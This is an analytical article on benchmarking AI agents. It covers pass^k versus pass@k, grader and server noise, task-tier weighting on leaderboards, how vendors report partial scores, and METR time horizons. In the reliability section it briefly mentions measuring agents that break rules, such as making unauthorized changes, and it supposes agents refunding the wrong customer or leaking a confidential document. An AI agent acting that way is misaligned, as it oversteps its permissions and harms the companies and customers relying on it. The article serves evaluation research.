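An agent with a 5% chance of passing each task may pass nothing in a single round. After eight rounds, it would have passed about a third of the tasks at least once. But pass^8, which counts only tasks passed in all eight rounds, would still be zero, as it would for an agent with a 30% chance. pass^8 therefore can't rank agents on a tier where they all usually fail.

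*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with real agents. It tested 17 combinations of model and harness, giving each three attempts at each of 21 problems in single-cell biology. The agent receives raw or nearly raw measurements from individual cells and must work out, for example, which immune cells are reacting to a tumor. It passes only if its structured answer matches the reference exactly.

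| Model and harness | Runs passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed at least twice | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 16 of 63 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Pi | 11 of 63 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 10 of 63 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 7 of 63 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, Pi | 6 of 63 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3, Pi | 1 of 63 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

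Gemini 3.1 Pro solved as many different tasks as the leader but none of them on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 passed fewer runs but solved two tasks every time, which account for six of its seven passes. Eight of the 17 combinations, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, passed no task all three times, so they tie at zero on pass^3, although each solved between one and eight tasks at least once. Every agent failed the same five tasks on every attempt, and repetition alone can't show whether those tasks are too hard or faulty.

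An evaluator can get more information from the same runs by choosing a smaller k. An agent that passes a task three times in eight has a pass^8 of zero but a pass^2 of 3/28, or 11%. Li and colleagues instead propose raising each task's pass rate to the power k, and point out that the result stays above zero even when an agent has fewer than k passes. This helps little on hard tasks, because an agent that passes half its attempts gets a pass^20 of about one in a million.

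Partial scores also allow finer comparisons. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 software engineering tasks, on which agents have up to 20 hours per run and receive a score from 0 to 100%. Each model attempts every task five times. The leaderboard ranks models by their mean score and also gives their best and worst scores. If an agent's runs at a task score 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 20%, its mean is 68% but its worst score is 20%. The worst score can distinguish an agent that always makes good progress from one that sometimes produces almost nothing, even if neither ever finishes. Worst scores can only be compared between agents with the same number of runs, because an extra run can lower the worst score but never raise it.

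### Variation that doesn't come from the agent

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and an early choice can change the rest of a long run. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero where models allowed it, but results still varied between runs. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding errors in the model's arithmetic, which can change with how busy the servers are.

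Partial scores also vary from run to run. In APEX-Agents, the standard deviation of an agent's score on a task over eight runs averaged 0.14, so a run that scored 0.5 could easily have scored 0.4 or 0.6.

But some of the variation between runs comes from the simulated user in ThinkingBox, which is also a model and words its replies differently each time. Li and colleagues had two other models check 19,390 of these replies, and the models flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined. Even so, some failures may have started with a wrong detail from the simulated user.

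Some of the variation in scores comes from the graders. In scBench-Long, four judge models also gave partial credit for progress through each analysis. Their scores for the same run had a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, almost as large as the 6.3 points between separate attempts at the same task.

Repetition magnifies rare grading and server errors. If an agent always does flawless work but such errors wrongly fail 1% of runs, its chance of passing all 20 runs (pass^20) is only 82%. If an agent always fails but the grader wrongly accepts 1% of its runs, its chance of passing at least one of 20 (pass@20) is 18%. Lucky guesses also raise pass@k. An agent that picks at random from four possible answers has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight runs. An evaluator who sees a single pass among many failures should read that run before treating it as a sign of ability.

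Evaluators also differ in how they treat server errors. Li and colleagues count them as failures, while DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks that Epoch AI tracks, excludes them. Two published pass^k figures may therefore differ even if the agents are equally consistent.

Measured reliability also depends on how strict the grader is. In ShellBench's restaurant task, agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, so a user who wanted only a restaurant would find them very consistent. But they passed only 220 runs. In 518 of the failed runs, their only mistake was not naming all the files that supported the choice.

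### More tasks or more runs

Snorkel AI needed tens of thousands of runs to give each agent three attempts and test the best ones at several effort settings. Running a single model five times on each of FrontierSWE's 34 tasks could take up to 3,400 hours. Sun and colleagues report that leading agents cost $3 to $10 per run, so running one eight times on each of the 38 Last-Exam tasks would cost roughly $900 to $3,000.

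An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more runs at each task. If the tasks are a random sample of some kind of work, Li and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of the average pass rate. With M tasks and n runs at each,

variance = (B + W/n) / M

B is the variance between tasks, which is large when the agent finds some tasks much easier than others. W is the variance within tasks, which is large when the agent's results often change from run to run. Running each task more times reduces only the W part, while adding more tasks reduces both parts.

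Suppose B is 0.15, W is 0.10 and the evaluator can afford 400 runs. Running 400 tasks once each gives an average pass rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Running 200 tasks twice each gives 3.2 points, and running 50 tasks eight times each gives 5.7. If the evaluator only needs the average pass rate, the best use of the money is to run as many different tasks as possible, once each.

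In the ThinkingBox results, extra runs can do little to make this average more precise. Claude Opus 5's pass rate has a standard error of 1.9 points after 20 runs per task, and it would have been about 2.1 with one. Kimi K3's results vary much more between runs, so repetition reduces its standard error further, from about 2.2 points to 1.6. The other 19 runs are mainly useful for showing how differently the two models behave.

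Repeating tasks makes more sense when the evaluator can't add new ones or wants to compare two agents on the same set. In such a comparison, much of the difference in difficulty between tasks cancels out, so run-to-run variation makes up more of the remaining uncertainty.

A reasonable compromise is to run every task once and then repeat a random sample eight times. The evaluator should choose the sample before seeing any results. Repeating only the tasks the agent passed would overstate its ability, and repeating only its failures would understate it.

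An evaluator who only needs to know whether an agent passes all eight runs can also stop at the first failure, and one who only needs to know whether it passes at least once can stop at the first pass. If an agent passes 5% of its runs, checking whether it can pass eight in a row takes an average of about 1.05 runs per task. However, so few runs would show almost nothing about how often the agent succeeds.

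### Reliability beyond repetition

An agent can pass the same test every time and still fail when a customer words the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues therefore divide reliability into four dimensions, which they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. It covers the agent's results, the actions it takes and the resources it uses.
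- Robustness is whether it still works when conditions change. They cause errors in the agent's tools, alter details such as date formats and field names, and reword the instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence is a good guide to its success. The agent rates its confidence after each task.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as the ban on unauthorized changes, and how much harm results.

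Their measure of consistent results differs from pass^k. If p is the agent's pass rate on a task, the measure is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

This score is 1 when the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 when it passes half the time. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0, if there are enough runs to estimate p well. On the hardest tier, an agent could score 1 because it always fails, so the score is useful only alongside a pass rate.

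The robustness measures divide the agent's pass rate under changed conditions by its normal pass rate, so they are undefined on such a tier if the normal rate is zero. An evaluator also needs both successes and failures to test whether the agent's confidence separates them.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They excluded the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Pass rates rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well with tool errors and altered formats, but many had trouble with reworded instructions, which seems a much milder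 change.

The size of the overall improvement depends on how the dimensions are combined. The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. Each benchmark was run with only one harness, and other harnesses could give different results.

Below a 100% pass rate, two equally capable agents can be very different to work with, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are on ThinkingBox, so reliability is worth measuring separately from capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough to pass every time would be consistent by definition, but they say current agents are far from that. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since someone using an agent to brainstorm would not want the same ideas every time.

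### When retries are good enough

Strict consistency also matters less if a user can easily check the work and try again. With a perfect checker and up to eight attempts per task, the erratic agent would complete 99.6% of its tasks, using an average of about two attempts per task. The steady agent would still complete only 50%, and would use all eight attempts on every task it can't do. By the same reasoning, Kimi K3 would be a better choice than Claude Opus 5 for the ThinkingBox tasks, since it passed 93.9% of them at least once, compared with 79.1% for Claude Opus 5.

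A low price per attempt can strengthen the case for retries. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of its attempts at an estimated $0.19 each, while GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at $1.10. Three attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol cost about half as much as one by GPT-6 Astra.

This argument works well for some software and mathematics, where tests or a proof checker can reject bad attempts. But it depends heavily on the checker, especially on hard tasks. Suppose a checker accepts all correct work but also accepts 5% of incorrect work, and the user keeps trying until it accepts something. If the agent passes half its runs, about 95% of the accepted results are correct. If the agent passes only 5% of its runs, about 51% are. The checker has the same error rate in both cases, but the weaker agent submits much more incorrect work.

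Failed attempts must also be harmless. ThinkingBox restores every record before the next attempt, but a company can't do the same after its agent has refunded the wrong customer or sent out a confidential document. The agent can make its attempts on a copy of the system first, if the company has a realistic enough copy.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether someone reviews its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reads every change, but unacceptable for answering customers without supervision. Review also takes time, and a person who has to read eight long attempts to find a good one may prefer to do the task themselves.

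If an agent's confidence were reliably higher on successful runs than on failed ones, the user could accept the confident results and would only need to check or repeat the others. Rabanser and colleagues found that on τ-bench, recent models' confidence had become better at separating successes from failures. On GAIA it had not improved noticeably, and some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones.

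## Combining tiers into one figure and following it over time

Most leaderboards rank agents by a single figure that averages their results on easy and hard tasks. This figure depends on the proportion of each, so changing the tasks can change it even if the agents stay the same.

### How the task mix affects the overall score

An overall pass rate is a weighted average of the pass rates on the tiers. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 38.1% of the Near-Term tasks on Agents' Last Exam, 22.7% of the Full-Spectrum tasks and none of the Last-Exam tasks. Three reasonable ways of combining those results give three different answers:

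| Weighting | Calculation | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| By tier size | (67 × 38.1 + 55 × 22.7 + 38 × 0) / 160 | 23.8% |
| Equal weight for each tier | (38.1 + 22.7 + 0) / 3 | 20.3% |
| By size, without the hardest tier | (67 × 38.1 + 55 × 22.7) / 122 | 31.2% |

Sun and colleagues publish a fourth figure, 24.0%, which counts each of the 152 different tasks once. The size-weighted average differs slightly because some tasks belong to two tiers and count twice.

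The weights also determine how much progress on hard tasks raises the overall pass rate. If an agent passes three more Last-Exam tasks, its overall pass rate rises by 1.9 points when tiers are weighted by size and by 2.6 points when they are weighted equally. Three more Near-Term passes raise it by 1.9 and 1.5 points, respectively.

Different weights can reverse a ranking. On Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the original version of the benchmark, MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Claude Code leads Kimi K3 in Kimi Code by 29.4% to 28.8% when each tier is weighted by its number of tasks. With equal weights, Kimi K3 leads by 26.1% to 25.7%, because it passed four of the hardest tasks and MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed two.

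None of these mixes is likely to match a particular company's work. If the company's tasks resemble those in one tier, the pass rate on that tier is more useful than any average.

### Version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58 of 152 tasks (38.2%) on the archived leaderboard and 53 of 122 (43.4%) on the version 1.1 leaderboard. Its mean partial score also rose, from 63.2% to 71.6%. Snorkel AI lists the same model, harness and effort setting both times, so these increases are not evidence of a better model.

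Snorkel AI hasn't published enough to explain the rise. Its general policy is to release a new public set about every six months, moving some private tasks into it and retiring some public ones. For version 1.1, it gives the number of tasks and their breakdown by industry, but no results by tier and no list of the tasks that were added, removed or regraded. Readers therefore can't tell from the leaderboards whether the hardest tier still exists.

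The two easier tiers, Near-Term and Full-Spectrum, share at least two tasks. Cursor's Composer 2.5 passed 23 Near-Term tasks, 10 Full-Spectrum tasks and no Last-Exam tasks, but only 31 different tasks overall. The two tiers' task counts, 67 and 55, add up to 122, so together they had at most 120 different tasks.

Agents' pass rates don't answer the question either. The middle column of this table shows what each agent's pass rate on the original version would have been without the hardest tier.

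| Agent | Original version | Original version, two easier tiers | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 38.2% | 44.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 34.2% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 28.3% | 34.4% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 30.6% | 39.8% | 30.3% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Claude Code | 29.6% | 36.9% | 29.5% |

The first three agents scored about what they would have if the hardest tier had been removed. The last two scored much lower than that, although they ran at a higher effort setting on version 1.1. The sample tasks for version 1.1 also include laying out a circuit board and extracting data from an annual report, both kinds of work in the hardest tier. Opus 5.5's score may have risen because hard tasks were removed, easier ones replaced them, or the graders changed, or partly by luck. A pass rate of 43% on 122 tasks has a standard error of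 about 4.5 points.

Readers can still compare agents within version 1.1, where GPT-6.2 Astra now leads with 47.5%, but even there they need to check which version a number comes from. A chart on the version 1.1 page shows 15.8% as the best result for Claude Code, while the table above it shows Opus 5.5 at 43.4% in Claude Code. The chart's figure is left over from the original version.

### Which figure developers quote

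OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model family, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol set "a new high of 53.6" on Agents' Last Exam. This figure is the mean partial score out of 100. The announcement doesn't mention the full-pass rate, and a table further down gives Sol's score as 52.7%. A week later, Berkeley RDI, whose researchers lead the benchmark, reported both the 53.6 average and a full-pass rate of 30.6%.

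OpenAI did the same with its next major model. *GPT-6 Astra* lists 59.3% for Agents' Last Exam, while the pass rate for the same result was 34.2%. The table labels the OSWorld 2.0 result as a partial score, but not the Agents' Last Exam result. Google DeepMind also reports partial credit. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 75.8% on version 1.1 from a November model card and notes that it is an averaged rubric score from Google's own harness.

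A reader who mistakes 53.6 for a pass rate will think Sol finishes more than half the tasks, when it finishes fewer than a third.

A competitor's score can also change between announcements. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol was 13.1 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, which then scored 40.5%. The table in the Astra announcement lists Fable 5 at 48.7%, which reduces Sol's lead to 4.9 points. Neither model was new by then, so most of the original lead came from how Fable 5 had been run.

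### METR's time horizon

A time horizon summarizes an agent's results as a task length instead of an average. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50% or 80% success.

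The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where T is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which makes b almost exactly 1. The agent's odds of success are then simply T/t, so they halve each time the task length doubles. On a task of 15 minutes, the odds are about 4 to 1, or 80%. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate:

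| Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 6.6 minutes |
| 95% | 3.1 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds |

The last row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely. If one short task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent passes only 99% of them.

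A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether an agent is steady or erratic. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have an advantage over an overall pass rate because they depend less on how many easy tasks a benchmark contains. If an evaluator adds 50 short, easy tasks, every agent's pass rate goes up, but the fitted curve should barely move because the new results match its predictions for tasks of that length. The horizon changes if the new tasks are harder or easier than others of the same length.

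METR measured this effect when it revised its task suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR had also changed its evaluation software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software and found that the software explained only a small part of the changes. The record for version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam doesn't include a comparison like this.

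The horizon estimate also depends on the curve-fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in its analysis.

### Why long horizons are getting harder to measure

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold per year. METR's 80% horizons have generally been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. If that still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 4.5 to 7 hours.

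The update's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. If an agent passes nearly everything, an evaluator can't locate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. The revised suite had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. By May, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite, so it needed new tasks.

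Human performance is also becoming less useful as a standard of comparison. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks. The models' remaining weaknesses are in work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these need expert judges, who are slower than automated scoring and may disagree. Models are improving on these tasks too.

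An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much the horizons depend on METR's assumptions by allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons are less certain than the trend, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

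However, increasing a horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

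A bigger dispute is whether horizons on test tasks carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps count against the extrapolations more than against METR's measurements. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of by an algorithm. A 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks therefore doesn't mean an agent can do 27 hours of a typical employee's work.

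### What a zero today says about next year

Pass rates on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam soon rose from near zero. In June, no mainstream agent passed more than one of the tier's 38 tasks, and most passed none. On the archived leaderboard, 24 of 45 agents have passed at least one. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with six passes (15.8%) and a mean partial score of 33.9%. The highest mean partial score in June was 12.8%.

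Better models explain only part of this rise. Snorkel AI also lists newer runs of agents that Sun and colleagues had already tested, and these scored higher too:

| Agent | Overall pass rate, Sun and colleagues | Overall pass rate, archived leaderboard | Last-Exam passes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 26.6% | 0 and 1 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | 25.7% | 0 and 3 |
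| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 27.0% | 0 and 1 |

All three agents at first passed no tasks on the hardest tier, and each later passed at least one with the same model. A larger budget may have helped the two Claude models, whose later runs cost about twice as much, but it can't explain the gain for GPT-5.5, whose later runs cost slightly less. Snorkel AI doesn't give reasons for the gains, and it warns that the version of Fable 5 it tested may be weaker than the model at its best.

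To find out how much the models themselves improved, it is better to compare agents on the same leaderboard and in the same harness. These four models all ran in Codex:

| Model | All tasks passed | Last-Exam tasks passed | Last-Exam mean partial score | Estimated cost, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 2.6% | 14.2% | $602 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 5.3% | 19.4% | $772 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | 13.2% | 26.7% | $318 |
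| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 10.5% | 27.4% | $1,100 |

GPT-6 Astra passed about 12 more tasks than GPT-5.5 while reading and writing nearly the same number of tokens, and GPT-6 Sol passed about eight more at roughly half the cost. Most of this looks like real improvement. In a similar comparison, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort beat GPT-5.5 at high effort in the same harness. However, using an older run as the baseline makes the gain look larger. Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 is about ten tasks when measured from the 24.0% that Sun and colleagues report, but about six from the newer run.

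Some of the gain could also come from developers tuning their models or harnesses to the 38 tasks, which are all public.

Mathematics is a common example of scores rising quickly on a benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. Most of the percentages OpenAI publishes for this tier fit a set of 41 problems, which would mean Astra missed one. But these scores are for a second version of the problems, on which GPT-5.5 had already scored 72.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%. OpenAI's figures for this version show the tier going from mostly solved to almost completely solved, and include no score of zero. Measuring the rise from low scores on the first version would count the effect of the revision as progress.

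ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents must work out how unfamiliar environments behave, is a better example of a score that started near zero. In July, OpenAI reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9%. OpenAI ran Astra in a harness with two changed settings, which it says were not aimed at this test, but repeated its July score for Sol. Running Sol with the new settings would show how much of the increase is due to the settings.

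METR's curve gives a rough idea of how soon an agent that scores zero on a tier could start passing tasks. Suppose b is 1 and the tier has 38 tasks, each 100 times as long as the agent's 50% horizon. The agent passes about 1% of such tasks, so it has roughly a two-in-three chance of scoring zero. If its horizon grows tenfold in a year, the tasks are then ten times as long as its horizon. Its expected pass rate rises to about 9%, or three or four tasks, and its chance of scoring zero again falls below 3%.

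That calculation assumes that the tier improves as fast as METR's software tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where code can check the answers and developers can use those checks in training. Professional work that only experts can judge may improve more slowly. A zero caused by a missing tool or a short time limit can disappear as soon as someone changes the set-up. If a task's grader rejects every correct answer, the pass rate will stay at zero however good the agents become.
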